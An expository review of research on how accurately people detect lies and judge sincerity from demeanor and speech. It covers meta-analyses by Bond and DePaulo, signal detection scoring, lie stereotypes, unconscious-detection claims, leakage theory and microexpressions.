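# How accurately people judge sincerity from demeanor and speech

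## What sincerity is and how judgments of it are tested

A judgment of sincerity is a decision about whether a person means what they say. Jurors judge the sincerity of witnesses, employers that of applicants, and nearly everyone that of friends and strangers. Often the person judging has little to go on except the speaker's words and demeanor (face, gaze, posture, voice and way of talking). Some institutions openly rely on demeanor. According to *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006), American courts instruct jurors to consider a witness's "demeanor upon the witness stand" but keep deception experts and lie-detecting machines away from the jury.

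Psychologists have tested judgments of sincerity in experiments since the 1940s. Bond and DePaulo pooled 206 reports covering 24,483 judges and found that people correctly tell lies from truths about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The meaning of such a figure depends on what counts as a lie and how the experimenter scores each judgment.

### Lies, errors and half-truths

Most philosophers hold that speakers are sincere if they have the state of mind their words express, such as a belief for an assertion, an intention for a promise, or gratitude for thanks. Eriksson (2009), in *Straight talk*, calls this the orthodox view and raises the difficulty that people can be wrong about their own minds. In his example, Michael mistakenly believes that he likes cherries and says that he does. On the orthodox view he is not sincere, because he lacks the attitude he expresses, even though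 he is describing himself as he sees himself. Eriksson suspects that "sincerity" covers several ideas, and one of them, presenting oneself as one takes oneself to be, would count Michael as sincere. The two ideas rarely conflict for plain factual statements, but they easily can for statements about one's own motives.

Lying is narrower than insincerity. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) gives the traditional definition of lying, which has four conditions: the speaker makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it. The statement need not be false. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner tries to mislead his guards by making up a hiding place for his comrade, and the comrade turns out to be hiding there. The prisoner lied, although what he said was true. A witness who misremembers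 the color of a car, on the other hand, is wrong but sincere. Checking a statement against the facts therefore doesn't by itself settle whether the speaker lied.

Some philosophers define lying without requiring an intention to deceive. Thomas Carson imagines a student who cheated but denies it to a dean who plainly knows the truth, because this dean punishes only students who confess. Carson counts the denial as a lie even though the student isn't trying to fool anybody. This dispute doesn't affect the experiments, because the sender's task is to be believed.

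Unlike lying, deception requires success, so a lie that nobody believes is still a lie but doesn't deceive anyone. People can also deceive without lying or saying anything, as an unmarried person can by wearing a wedding ring. Even a true statement can deceive. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend this week. She truthfully answers that he has been sick with mononucleosis for two weeks, but leaves out that she had a date with him the night before.

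### Whether a statement is a lie and whether a motive is real

A job applicant says that she managed a team of ten, and later that she wants to build her career at the firm. Judging her honesty requires different evidence for each claim, though people tend to treat both as one question. The first is about a fact that she either believes or doesn't, and a former colleague could confirm it, but a colleague couldn't confirm the second because it is about what she intends.

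*Lying by promising* (Marsili, 2016) argues that a promise is insincere only if the speaker either does not intend to keep it or believes that they will not. Whether a promise is kept therefore proves little about whether it was sincere. The applicant, for example, may have meant hers in March and changed her mind in June. Professed loyalty is even harder to assess, because it has no due date, can coexist with other motives, and may fade without the person noticing. Michael's problem with cherries also arises here in a more serious form, since an employee may sincerely believe he is loyal and be mistaken.

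Nearly all the experiments test judgments of a single statement. In some, people misreport their attitudes, for instance by telling an artist that they like a painting they dislike, but the judge still assesses only one short message. Bond and DePaulo also left out studies in which sender and judge already knew each other. Applying their results to a colleague's long-professed loyalty is therefore an inference, which is fair for a first impression but weaker when the judge has had months to watch what the colleague does.

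### The standard experiment

The philosopher Graham, in *Deception detection research*, describes the usual design. An experimenter recruits senders, most often college students, to tell some truths and some lies. They may describe a film they have just watched, or take part in a mock crime and then answer questions about it. The experimenter records what they say. Judges then watch the clips, listen to them or read transcripts, knowing that some of the messages are lies but not how many, and mark each one as a lie or a truth. In about a quarter of Bond and DePaulo's samples, judges rated honesty on a scale instead. Because the experimenter knows which messages are lies, scoring a judge is much like grading a true/false test.

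Often the experimenter tells the sender to lie, which researchers call a sanctioned lie. Critics have long objected that a student who lies because a psychologist asked her to has nothing at stake and may be doing something closer to acting. Other studies use lies that people chose to tell, drawn from sources such as footage of suspects under interrogation or of public figures making statements that later evidence confirmed or refuted. The stakes in these cases are real, but it is less certain who lied, because researchers depend on what investigators later found, and unsolved cases never enter the sample. Graham replies to the critics that the pooled studies already include lies by murderers and lies to lovers, so the overall finding does not depend only on students who were told to lie.

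A typical study in Bond and DePaulo's collection had 41 judges and 16 senders, with one message of about 52 seconds from each sender. That yields 656 verdicts, but on only 16 people. Some senders seem dishonest to judges whether or not they are lying, and in a small set two or three of them can skew the result. Zloteanu and Vuorre (2024) stress this problem in *A Tutorial for Deception Detection Analysis*. In 343 of the 384 groups of judges, exactly half the messages were lies. Judges in 94% of the groups had not seen the sender beforehand, and only about one group in eight had any special incentive to judge well.

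### Scoring the verdicts

Suppose a judge hears 100 messages, 50 truths and 50 lies, and gives these invented verdicts.

| | Judged true | Judged a lie | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truths | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| Lies | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| All messages | 65 | 35 | 100 |

A judge who correctly identifies 35 of 50 truths and 20 of 50 lies is 55% accurate overall, but 70% accurate on truths and 40% accurate on lies. Her accuracy differs because she answers "true" 65 times when only 50 messages are true. Researchers call this tendency to answer "true" truth bias, and the resulting gap between accuracy on truths and accuracy on lies the veracity effect.

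In a test with 50 truths and 50 lies, a judge who calls every statement true gets all the truths right and all the lies wrong. He scores 50% without distinguishing truths from lies. A judge who calls every statement a lie also scores 50%. Measuring accuracy on only truths or only lies would make one of these judges look perfect.

The base rate, here the share of lies among the messages, matters just as much. Levine, in *Deception and Deception Detection*, gives a rule that he and Hee Sun Park worked out for predicting a score when the base rate changes:

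overall accuracy = (accuracy on truths × share of truths) + (accuracy on lies × share of lies)

If the judge in the table heard 90 truths and 10 lies, her accuracy would rise to (0.70 × 0.90) + (0.40 × 0.10), or 67%, although her skill had not changed. The man who calls everything true would score 90%. Her accusations, however, would be right much less often. In the balanced set she said "lie" 35 times and was right 20 times, or 57%. In the new set she would say it 31 times, for about 27 truths and 4 lies, and be right 13% of the time. An accuracy rate from an experiment in which half the statements are lies therefore can't be applied to a setting where lies are rare or common without redoing this arithmetic.

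Psychologists separate skill from bias with signal detection theory, a framework for decisions under uncertainty. Each message leaves the judge with some impression of deceptiveness, which we can picture as a point on a line. The points for truths form one bell curve and the points for lies form another, which is shifted toward the deceptive end if the judge can detect any difference. Discrimination, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centers of the two curves in standard deviations. The response threshold is the point on the line beyond which the judge says "lie".

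Both can be worked out from the table. The judge's hit rate, the share of lies she called lies, is 0.40. Her false-alarm rate, the share of truths she called lies, is 0.30. Writing z for the function that turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve,

d′ = z(0.40) − z(0.30) = −0.25 − (−0.52) = 0.27

so the two curves overlap almost entirely. Her threshold lies about half a standard deviation above the average truth, which is why she lets so many lies through. A more suspicious judge with the same d′ might set the threshold a quarter of a standard deviation below the average truth. He would catch 70% of the lies, wrongly accuse 60% of the truth tellers, and also end up at 55% overall. If a third judge, no less discerning, were so reluctant to accuse that only 5% of truth tellers fell foul of her, she would catch about 8% of the lies and score 52%. The drop from 55% to 52%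 reflects caution and nothing else. For the man who calls everything true the formula breaks down, because both his rates are zero and z has no finite value there. His hit rate and false-alarm rate are equal, though, and that is what no discrimination looks like. Records as extreme as his do turn up when judges see only a few messages, and Zloteanu and Vuorre note that researchers then have to discard the data or adjust them, at some cost either way.

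The practical importance of the choice between percentage correct and d′ is less clear than the theory suggests. The two correlated at .988 across the 207 groups for which Bond and DePaulo could compute both, so a study that scores high on one scores high on the other. *How Analytic Approaches Shape Deception Detection Results*, a reanalysis of 14 experiments with 32,776 verdicts, also found them nearly interchangeable, but its raw and signal-detection measures of bias diverged. Zloteanu and Vuorre maintain that percentage correct measures performance on a task and d′ measures an ability, however closely the two correlate. Percentage correct is therefore enough for comparing average accuracy between ordinary studies. Claims about who is trusting and who is suspicious need signal-detection measures, and these differences are large. In Bond and DePaulo's data, the groups that caught more lies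 tended to recognize fewer truths (r = −.53), which Bond and DePaulo attribute mainly to where judges set the threshold for calling a statement a lie.

### What people think liars look like

Judges in these experiments already have beliefs about how liars behave. *A World of Lies* (2006) reports a survey of such beliefs by the Global Deception Research Team, 90 researchers whom Charles Bond recruited by e-mail. In each of 58 countries, they asked 20 men and 20 women, "How can you tell when people are lying?" The 2,320 respondents gave 11,157 answers, which two coders sorted into 103 beliefs. The most common belief, mentioned by 64% of respondents, was that liars avoid eye contact. Nervousness came next at 28%, followed by incoherent speech and body movements at about 25% each. Avoiding eye contact was the most common answer in 51 of the 58 countries. Even in the United Arab Emirates, where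 it was least common, a fifth of respondents mentioned it.

People answering an open question mention only what comes to mind, so the team followed up with a questionnaire in 63 countries, 46 of them from the first round. When asked whether liars look at the other person's eyes more than usual, less than usual or neither, 71.5% of respondents chose less. About 65% thought that liars shift their posture more, and about as many thought that liars touch and scratch themselves more. Respondents were more divided about nervousness than the open answers had suggested, with 55% saying that liars act nervous and 27% that they act calm.

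Most of the respondents were students, and a sample of 40 people is too small to represent a country. Still, these limits don't easily explain the agreement across 75 countries and 43 languages. That agreement doesn't show that the belief is correct, and experiments have found little connection between averted gaze and lying. The team suggests that the stereotype works as social control. In their view, adults everywhere want children to feel ashamed of lying and to expect to get caught, and people who feel ashamed look away. They describe these ideas as speculative, and the survey has no data on how people acquired the belief.

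Only 0.33% of the answers mentioned a speaker's motives or circumstances, and 0.10% mentioned confessions. The wording of the question may partly explain this. Where collaborators found the English question too colloquial, they asked what "signs" or "clues" people use, which tends to prompt a list of mannerisms. When Park, Levine and colleagues asked American students in 2002 to recall a particular lie they had discovered, the students said they had found out through confessions, physical evidence and other people, usually some time after the lie.

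## How accurately people distinguish lies from truths

The 54% average describes people who judged a stranger from a short message alone. Bond and DePaulo gathered the English-language studies available before September 2005 and excluded any in which judges had training, instructions on what to watch for, polygraph records or coded transcripts. They also excluded studies that used only lies or only truths. That left 6,651 messages from 4,435 senders. Of the 206 reports, 73 were unpublished. Journals may prefer striking results, but accuracy was nearly the same in the unpublished reports (53.8%) as in the published ones (53.2%).

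### The average and its spread

In 292 groups, judges gave lie-or-truth verdicts, and the groups' average accuracy ranged from 31% to 73%. Half of the averages lay between 50% and 58%, and fewer than one in seven exceeded 60%. The outliers come from studies with few verdicts. Results fall closer to the mean as the number of verdicts grows, and the largest study, with 10,304 verdicts, had an average of 54.3%. After allowing for chance differences in which judges took part, Bond and DePaulo put the standard deviation between studies at only 4.5 points. Researchers occasionally report 70% accuracy as a breakthrough, but Bond and DePaulo attribute such results to random variation.

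Judges recognized 61% of the truths and 47% of the lies. Truth bias is part of the reason they missed so many lies, since they called about 56% of all messages true.

The same performance looks far more impressive as an effect size. Bond and DePaulo took the difference between how truthful judges found true statements and how truthful they found lies, then divided it by a standard deviation, usually that of the judges' scores. The resulting effect size, d, is about 0.40, which is larger than roughly 60% of the effects in a compilation of 474 lines of research in social psychology.

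A d of 0.40 is consistent with 54% accuracy because d is calculated from judges' scores, each of which averages several verdicts. Judges call 61% of truths true and about 52% of lies true, and this 9-point gap gives a d of 0.40 if their scores have a standard deviation of a little over 20 points. Averaging cancels much of the error in individual verdicts, so d′, which averaged 0.24, is a better guide for a single message. At a d′ of 0.24, the curves for truths and lies overlap so much that even the best threshold yields only 55% correct verdicts. The Association for Psychological Science's *Response Times Do Not Imply Accurate Unconscious Lie Detection* illustrates the same problem with an everyday example from Volker Franz and Ulrike von Luxburg. Men weigh more than women on average, but anyone who guessed an adult's sex from weight alone would often be wrong.

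The most useful figure for a decision about one person is the share of "lie" verdicts that are correct, which was 55.8% when half the messages were lies. If an employer thinks an applicant is as likely to be lying as not, a typical judge's verdict of "lie" should raise that estimate from 50% to about 56%. With thousands of verdicts, a psychologist can be sure that this difference is real, but it is too small to help the employer much in deciding about one applicant.

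### Medium, preparation and contact with the sender

None of the conditions that Bond and DePaulo examined moved the average far. The table compares the studies run under each condition.

| Condition | Correct verdicts | Messages judged true |
|---|---|---|
| Silent video | 50.5% | 52.2% |
| Sound only | 53.0% | 58.8% |
| Video with sound | 54.0% | 56.3% |
| Sender had no special incentive | 53.4% | 57.2% |
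| Sender had an incentive | 53.9% | 53.4% |
| Sender unprepared | 53.2% | 56.3% |
| Sender prepared | 53.7% | 55.5% |
| Judge had no prior exposure to sender | 53.4% | 56.1% |
| Judge had prior exposure | 54.2% | 58.4% |
| Sender talked with the judge | 52.3% | 65.3% |
| Sender talked with someone else | 54.1% | 55.5% |

Studies that differ in one of these respects usually differ in others too, so Bond and DePaulo also pooled experiments that varied a single condition. Fifty of these varied the medium. Judges did worse with silent video than with any medium that gave them the words. With silent video, d was 0.44 lower than for video with sound, 0.37 lower than for sound alone and 0.28 lower than for a written transcript. Transcripts, recordings and full video didn't differ reliably from one another, so seeing the speaker added nothing measurable once judges had the words. This raises doubts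 about courts' instructions to jurors to study a witness's demeanor, since silent video shows only visible demeanor.

In 15 experiments, judges were slightly better at telling lies from truths when senders had no time to plan (a difference in d of 0.14), and planned messages seemed somewhat more honest. Comparisons across studies gave mixed results. Prior exposure to the sender has a larger effect. In 21 comparisons, judges who had encountered the sender before were 55.9% accurate, against 52.3% for judges who had not.

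The experiments found no reliable difference in accuracy between people who talked with the sender and people who only watched, even though a conversation partner can ask questions and watch the reaction. Conversation partners were more trusting, however. The table shows the same pattern, with partners calling 65% of messages true, though that figure comes from only 13 groups of judges. Bond and DePaulo suggest that people hesitate to call someone a liar in person, which would apply to most job interviews.

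### Skilled judges and believable senders

*Individual Differences in Judging Deception* (2008), a second meta-analysis by the same two psychologists, examined whether a few people are excellent lie detectors while most are guessing, which could also produce an average of 54%. It covered 12,704 judges, and Law, Jackson and colleagues summarize its results in *It's the deceiver, not the receiver* (2018). If skill varied much, a judge who did well on some of the messages would tend to do well on the rest. Psychologists measure this consistency with a reliability coefficient, which should be around .70 for a usable test. For judges' accuracy it was .13. Judges who caught more lies were also no better at recognizing truths (r = −.09). Senders were much more consistent, with some striking most judges as honest and others striking most as dishonest (reliability .75).

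Law and colleagues wondered whether people's reliance on a speaker's words was hiding differences in how well they read faces and voices. They asked 123 psychology students in Sydney, none fluent in German, to judge 12 recordings of Germans talking about matters such as their favorite music, abortion or skipping school. Seven of the recordings were lies. No gifted judges emerged, and the reliability of judges' accuracy was .15, compared with .94 for how easily speakers could be read. The share of judges who were right ranged from 19% for the hardest recording to 70% for the easiest. The students also took tests of intelligence, auditory processing and recognizing emotions in faces, but none predicted accuracy after the researchers corrected for the number of correlations they had run.

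The students were right 45.4% of the time, which is significantly worse than guessing. A second group, made up of 117 German speakers, was right 55.7% of the time, with reliabilities of .03 for judges and .97 for senders. The ten-point difference may be due to the senders rather than to understanding the language, because only 3 of the 18 recordings in the second study had also appeared in the first.

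Comparing .15 with .94 is somewhat unfair to the judges, because reliability rises with the number of observations, and each judge assessed 12 recordings while each recording had 123 judges. A rough correction, using the standard formula for how reliability changes with test length, lowers the senders' reliability from .94 to about .60 with 12 judges per recording. The same adjustment in the German study lowers it from .97 to about .83. Both are still far above the figures for judges.

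Levine and Masip (2021), working with Yasuhiro Daiku, measured how far such differences between senders can skew a small study. They used an earlier experiment in which 50 people each answered eight questions, lied in about half of their answers and judged everyone else, giving 19,348 usable verdicts. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 8 points among senders and 3 among judges. With nearly 400 verdicts per judge, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 2.5 points among judges, so they hardly differed in skill. However, judges varied in how often they believed others as much as senders varied in how often they were believed.

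The three researchers used these data to simulate thousands of smaller experiments. The results varied between experiments with a standard deviation of 6.2 points when all 500 verdicts concerned one sender, and 3.2 points when one judge gave all 500 verdicts, each on a different sender. They advise collecting at least 500 verdicts, and using 20 senders for a panel of 50 judges. The typical study in the 2006 meta-analysis had slightly fewer senders, at 16. But the average in the simulations stayed close to 55% whatever the mix of senders and judges. Using few senders makes a single study's result less reliable but doesn't bias it in either direction, so it is a much stronger reason to doubt isolated findings of 45% or 70% than the pooled 54%. Law and colleagues' 45.4% is probably a product of this variation, and they themselves suspect that their senders included honest people who looked dishonest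 and liars who looked honest.

### Stakes, strangers and students

Paul Ekman, a psychologist who studies how concealed emotions "leak" into behavior, is among the critics who object to low stakes. He argues that a liar with a lot to lose feels fear or guilt that is hard to hide, so serious lies should be easier to catch. In 20 experiments that varied how much senders wanted to be believed, Bond and DePaulo found that judges separated lies from truths slightly better when senders were motivated (d was 0.17 higher). Across the whole literature, however, accuracy was almost the same with an incentive (53.9%) as without one (53.4%).

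Motivation does change how honest people look. Senders with an incentive were less believable overall, and in silent video the share judged truthful fell from 54% to 47%. The incentive made no difference in sound recordings. Bond and DePaulo think that fear of being disbelieved makes people resemble the popular image of a liar, whether or not they are lying. If so, high stakes also make honest speakers less believable, and an applicant may seem less sincere just because they badly need the job.

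Bond and DePaulo counted any special incentive as motivation, which weakens the comparison because a student hoping for a prize is in a very different position from a suspect facing prison. They say that studies of high-stakes lies, and of lies people told without being asked to, also give accuracy rates within a few points of 50%. This is good evidence that serious lies are not obvious, but weaker evidence that stakes make no difference.

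Using strangers is harder to defend, because most judgments of sincerity that matter to people concern somebody they know. The benefit of prior exposure suggests that knowing a person's usual manner helps, but familiarity also makes people more willing to believe. Although Bond and DePaulo excluded long-term acquaintances from their meta-analysis, they report that such judges also score within a few points of 50%. Knowing someone well therefore doesn't seem to make people good judges of a single statement.

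Using students as judges looks like a smaller problem. Law and colleagues' German speakers came from the general public in two cities, had an average age of 29, and did about as well as the students in other studies. Moi and Shanks (2015), in *Can lies be detected unconsciously?*, cite a meta-analysis of 108 studies in which age, education and sex did not predict accuracy. Professional lie catchers aren't clearly more accurate either. But students may be unrepresentative in how much they trust the sender. Judge and sender often attend the same university, and Bond and DePaulo suspect that people are less wary of those who resemble them. Judges might believe an outsider less often without being any better at telling lies from truths.

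### Claims that people detect lies unconsciously

Another objection is that experimenters ask the wrong question, because people may register a lie unconsciously but lose that information when they have to give a verdict. *Indirect and Unconscious Deception Detection* (Sporer and Ulatowska, 2021) distinguishes two versions of this idea. In indirect detection, judges rate something other than honesty, such as whether the speaker seems to be thinking hard. Unconscious detection is a claim about the mental process behind the judgment.

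The best-known evidence for unconscious lie detection comes from Leanne ten Brinke and colleagues, who in 2014 showed people videos of suspects in a mock theft. Half of the suspects had taken $100 from a bookshelf, and all of them denied it. When asked directly who was lying, viewers did no better than chance. They then sorted words such as "honest" and "deceitful" into categories while photographs of the suspects flashed too briefly to notice. They sorted a word faster when it fitted the suspect, for example "deceitful" after the face of a thief. Ten Brinke and colleagues concluded that seeing a liar unconsciously activates ideas of deception. They later proposed an evolutionary reason. Calling someone a liar is socially risky, so it would be useful to sense a lie without becoming aware of it and having to confront the speaker. Street and Vadillo (2017) describe and dispute this explanation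 in *Can Ordinary People Detect Deception after All?*

Franz and von Luxburg reanalyzed the data, trying to sort guilty from innocent suspects by reaction time. Accuracy stayed close to chance wherever they set the cutoff. The two groups' average reaction times differed, but the distributions overlapped too much to classify individual suspects. *Advancing Research on Unconscious Priming* (2020) treats the original study as typical of a wider pattern. Researchers find near-chance performance on a direct task and an effect on an indirect one, then infer that the indirect task is more accurate. This inference fails if one result is a percentage of correct answers and the other is a difference between averages.

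Levine (2019), in *Five Reasons Why I Am Skeptical That Indirect or Unconscious Lie Detection*, compared indirect measures of lie detection with people's direct verdicts on the same scale. In the two experiments by ten Brinke and colleagues, the indirect measures gave a d of 0.32 and 0.27, while direct verdicts gave −0.23 and −0.01. The indirect measures did better than the direct verdicts in these experiments, but those verdicts were unusually inaccurate, and the indirect measures still fell short of the d of about 0.40 that direct verdicts usually give.

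Marc-André Reinhard and colleagues began a separate line of work in 2013, when they reported that distraction improves lie detection. Their participants watched people describe real or invented internships and then learned that some had lied. Those who spent the next three minutes on a puzzle judged more accurately than those who spent the time thinking about the videos. The theory was that people can unconsciously weigh many weak cues at once but focus on a few misleading ones when they think consciously. Reinhard and colleagues found the advantage in several experiments, which even Levine calls apparently compelling.

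Moi and Shanks tried to repeat Reinhard's study with 226 people in two online experiments. The original study had warned one comparison group about deception before the videos but not the others, so Moi and Shanks told everyone afterward and added a group that judged immediately. In the first experiment, all three groups did slightly worse than chance, and the distracted group had no advantage. Because the videos may have contained nothing to detect, Moi and Shanks coached their actors for the second experiment to display the cues that had seemed to help Reinhard's distracted participants, such as shifting posture more when lying. Overall accuracy rose to 55.8%, but d′ was 0.31 for the distracted group, 0.31 for those who judged immediately and 0.21 for those who deliberated, differences that could easily have arisen by chance. The data were about five times as likely if distraction had no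 effect as under the alternative hypothesis they tested.

Two experiments by Wu and colleagues in 2019 also failed to find the effect. By Levine's count, that makes five results in favor and four against. The failures deserve more weight than they get in a simple count, because Moi and Shanks had larger groups than Reinhard's first experiment and a cleaner comparison. Their videos were also much shorter than the ones in that experiment, though Reinhard had found the effect with even shorter ones.

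In 2020, Marielle Stel and colleagues induced distrust by having participants squint and trust by having them widen their eyes. Squinting participants rated truth tellers as more deceitful than liars (d = −0.89 in one study and −2.09 in another). Stel and colleagues attributed this partly to distrustful people thinking more deliberately and relying on false beliefs about how liars behave. Levine (2021), in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, objects that a useless cue can only pull accuracy toward chance. Accuracy so far below chance would require a cue that points strongly the wrong way or a very unusual set of people to judge. Stel and van Dijk (2021), in *Response*, reply that their participants did use one cue that points the wrong way, hand movements, and that earlier studies had not induced distrust. Hand movements may have contributed, but only 27.8%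 of participants mentioned them, so they can hardly account for an effect of that size.

Levine's explanation, which would cover most of these contradictions, is that snap judgments follow a speaker's overall demeanor. Their accuracy therefore depends on whether the liars in a study happen to look dishonest. With few senders, intuition will be more accurate than deliberation in some studies and less accurate in others. Researchers could test this by repeating the experiments with many more senders. Until such a test shows an advantage for intuition, there is little reason to trust a gut feeling over a considered verdict.

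### Lasting loyalty and people one knows well

According to Levine, the 54% figure holds only when lies and truths are equally likely and people judge on the spot from the sender's behavior, without being able to use evidence, motives or knowledge of the subject. Bond and DePaulo have similar reservations and add that experimenters make everyone lie, including people who hardly ever do. Outside the laboratory, some people lie far more than others, and someone who knows a speaker's record can use it to judge whether the speaker is lying.

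This research includes almost no judgments of lasting loyalty, partly because experimenters can't assign people to be loyal. They know which statements are lies because they arranged them, but to learn who is loyal they would have to follow people for years. Even then, an employee who never left might have stayed only because she had no better offer.

Prior exposure to a speaker improves accuracy by a few points, but familiarity and direct contact make people more reluctant to suspect a lie. A manager who has worked with someone for ten years has far more information than any judge in these experiments, but also more reason to give that person the benefit of the doubt. The pooled studies don't show which effect matters more.

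## Why speech and behavior reveal so little

People might judge sincerity badly because they overlook evidence, or because there is very little evidence to see and hear. Ekman and Friesen (1969) made the classic case for the first explanation in *Nonverbal Leakage and Clues to Deception*, proposing that liars who control their faces often give themselves away with their hands and feet.

### Leakage theory

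Ekman and Friesen were interested in serious lies, in which one person has a strong reason to hide something and the other is trying to discover it. Their example of the hardest case is a murderer testifying to a jury. Such a liar has to suppress signs of his real feelings and usually has to fake something else as well. A job applicant who hid her nerves by sitting perfectly still would look odd, so she must also act confident.

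Attempts to deceive can fail through leakage or deception clues. Leakage reveals the hidden information itself, as when someone talks pleasantly while making a fist. A deception clue shows only that something is amiss, as when a smile lasts too long and looks false.

Ekman and Friesen based their prediction about where to look on how well people monitor each part of the body. The face moves quickly, can make many distinct expressions, and is nearly always visible. Other people watch it and comment on it, so everyone gets practice controlling it. Legs and feet move slowly, make few distinct movements, and are hidden under a table in most conversations. Hardly anyone comments on them, so people pay little attention to their own. Hands fall in between. A liar should therefore control the face best and the feet worst, which would make the feet worth watching. Ekman and Friesen expected to see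 restless legs, small, unfinished movements to get away, or a person smiling while tearing at a fingernail.

Ekman and Friesen made one exception for the face, which reacts so fast that an expression can begin before the person notices and stops it or covers it with another. The result is a microexpression, which may be a fragment of the original expression or all of it compressed into a fraction of a second. Most observers miss microexpressions, although Ekman and Friesen reported that experienced clinicians could see them without slowing down the film.

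Ekman and Friesen's own evidence came from filmed interviews with psychiatric patients. They were sure in only three interviews that a patient was concealing something and what it was. One of these patients had entered the hospital with acute schizophrenia nine days earlier and now claimed to be well, though she later confirmed that she had still been anxious, confused and delusional. Ekman and Friesen showed the film without sound to people who didn't know she was a patient. Of the 27 who saw only her head, 70% called her cheerful and 44% called her nervous. Of the 28 who saw only her body, 11% called her cheerful and 64% called her nervous.

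That fits the theory, but the three films showed only two women. Ekman and Friesen acknowledged that they had not tested the theory directly, since they had not compared microexpressions with ordinary expressions or checked which movements gave viewers their impressions. They also noted that leakage might partly disappear once people knew about it, because a liar who has read that foot movements reveal deception can keep their feet still.

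### What liars do differently

Over the following decades, researchers recorded hundreds of people lying and telling the truth and measured their speech and behavior. Bella DePaulo and colleagues pooled 1,338 estimates of 158 cues in *Cues to deception* (2003). Many of the cues had little or no connection with lying. On average, though, liars were more tense and less forthcoming than truth tellers, and their stories were less convincing and had fewer ordinary imperfections.

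*Scientific Evidence and Cue Theories in Deception Research* (Levine, 2018) lists the cues from this meta-analysis that researchers had studied at least ten times. The table gives the strongest and some of the weakest. A positive d means liars showed more of the behavior.

| Cue | Studies | Difference between lies and truths (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of details | 24 | −0.30 |
| Sounding uncertain | 10 | +0.30 |
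| Seeming nervous | 16 | +0.27 |
| Vocal tension | 10 | +0.26 |
| Pitch of voice | 21 | +0.21 |
| Foot and leg movements | 28 | −0.09 |
| Shifts of posture | 29 | +0.05 |
| Eye contact | 32 | +0.01 |
| Fidgeting with one's own body | 18 | −0.01 |
| Hand movements | 29 | 0.00 |
| Smiling | 27 | 0.00 |

Dilated pupils had a larger effect, at 0.39, but fewer than ten studies had measured them.

Even the cues at the top of this table help little in judging a single speaker. If the number of details follows a bell curve in both truths and lies, a d of 0.30 means that a randomly chosen truth has more details than a randomly chosen lie about 58% of the time. A judge who counted details perfectly and set the best possible cutoff would be right about 56% of the time, only slightly more often than ordinary judges. A judge who relied on eye contact, the most popular cue, would be right about as often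 as by guessing.

Leakage theory also fits these results poorly. It predicts that legs and feet are the best place to look for signs of lying, but liars moved them slightly less than truth tellers, and the difference was not statistically significant. Liars also fidgeted with their own bodies about as much as truth tellers did, although Ekman and Friesen expected this kind of movement from a liar's hands. A defender of the theory could reply that counting movements misses the one revealing gesture, and that many of the people studied were students with little to lose. The first objection is fair, but it leaves observers with no rule for telling a revealing gesture from an ordinary one. The second can be tested because researchers have also studied people lying to the police.

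Some of the small effects in the table may be too large. Levine compares successive meta-analyses and finds that the effects of cues shrink as evidence accumulates. In 1981 the difference in pitch between lies and truths was d = 2.26, large enough to make a liar's voice obvious. By 2003 it was 0.21. Pupil dilation fell from 1.49 to 0.39 over the same period. The effect for hand movements grew from zero in 2003 to 0.38 in a later, smaller review, but the later figure came from only 5 studies with 308 people, compared with 29 studies with 951 people for the 2003 figure.

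Luke's *Lessons from Pinocchio* (2019) explains how research could make cues to deceit look more informative than they are. According to Brennen and Magnussen (2020), in *Research on Non-verbal Signs of Lies and Deceit*, Luke found that researchers had a great deal of freedom in coding behavior, that they underreported nonsignificant results, and that the literature contained far more significant results than studies of that size should produce. He then simulated the research process with different sample sizes, true effects and degrees of selective publication, and found that a literature like the existing one could arise even if every cue were worthless.

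Suppose a study compares 20 liars with 20 truth tellers. A difference between the groups must reach a d of about 0.64 to be statistically significant. If the cue is useless, most such studies will find a difference close to zero and may go unreported, while the occasional chance result of 0.64 or more gets published. When only a few studies have examined a cue, one or two of these results are enough to make it look useful on average.

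Luke's simulation shows that the published record is compatible with no cues at all, but it doesn't show that there are none. The findings on details and vocal pitch are based on a couple of dozen studies and may well hold up, though the values in the table should be read as upper estimates. Brennen and Magnussen go further and recommend that courts disregard nonverbal behavior and that legal psychologists stop looking for new signs of lying in it. They discuss a recent finding that liars hold deliberate eye contact for longer than truth tellers, the reverse of the popular belief. Even if the finding is correct, they ask what a court would compare a witness's eye contact with, since nobody knows how much that witness would make when telling the truth.

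### Microexpressions

Microexpressions have become the most popular part of leakage theory, and companies sell courses in spotting them. Matsumoto and Wilson (2023), whose affiliations include one such company, Humintell, reproduce a summary of the research. According to that summary, microexpressions are infrequent, and people who rely on them easily miss lies and accuse the innocent. The summary also states that many studies of deception mistook signs of stress and ambivalence for signs of lying.

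However often microexpressions occur, one shows at most that somebody felt an emotion, such as fear, and tried to hide it. An innocent suspect may be afraid that the police won't believe him and may try to hide that fear. To infer a lie from hidden fear, an observer has to know what the person is afraid of, and the face doesn't show that.

Brennen and Magnussen describe a direct test of microexpression training from 2019, in which people judged videos of real liars with a lot at stake. People trained to spot microexpressions scored below chance, as did those with bogus training or none. Because all three groups did worse than guessing, the choice of videos probably skewed the scores, and the result is weak evidence of how often microexpressions occur. It does count against the claim that spotting microexpressions, which ought to help against a convincing performance, is enough to see through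 one.

### Wrong cues or weak cues

Psychologists long blamed low accuracy mostly on judges using the wrong cues, since the popular belief that liars look away is wrong. But good cues may hardly exist, in which case even a judge who knew all of them would do poorly. Teaching judges better cues makes sense if they are using bad ones, but if the cues are weak, someone has to get liars and truth tellers to behave more differently.

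Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, tested these explanations against each other with the lens model. The psychologist Egon Brunswik devised the model for judgments based on imperfect signs, such as when a doctor judges from symptoms whether a patient has cancer. In the model, each cue has one correlation with what the sender is doing and another with what the judge decides.

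The number of details in a story, for example, has a correlation of −.20 with lying, meaning that liars give somewhat fewer details. (Hartwig and Bond recalculated this from DePaulo's data, and it is slightly stronger than the d of −0.30 in the table would imply.) Its correlation with being judged a liar is −.37, so judges tend to disbelieve accounts with few details. They are right to associate fewer details with lying, but they give the cue too much weight.

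Across 57 cues, those more strongly linked to lying were also more strongly linked to being judged a liar (r = .59). The correlation was higher (r = .72) in 25 samples where researchers had measured both links in the same senders. Many cues were more strongly linked to judgments than to lying, but Hartwig and Bond found no valid sign of lying that judges took for a sign of honesty.

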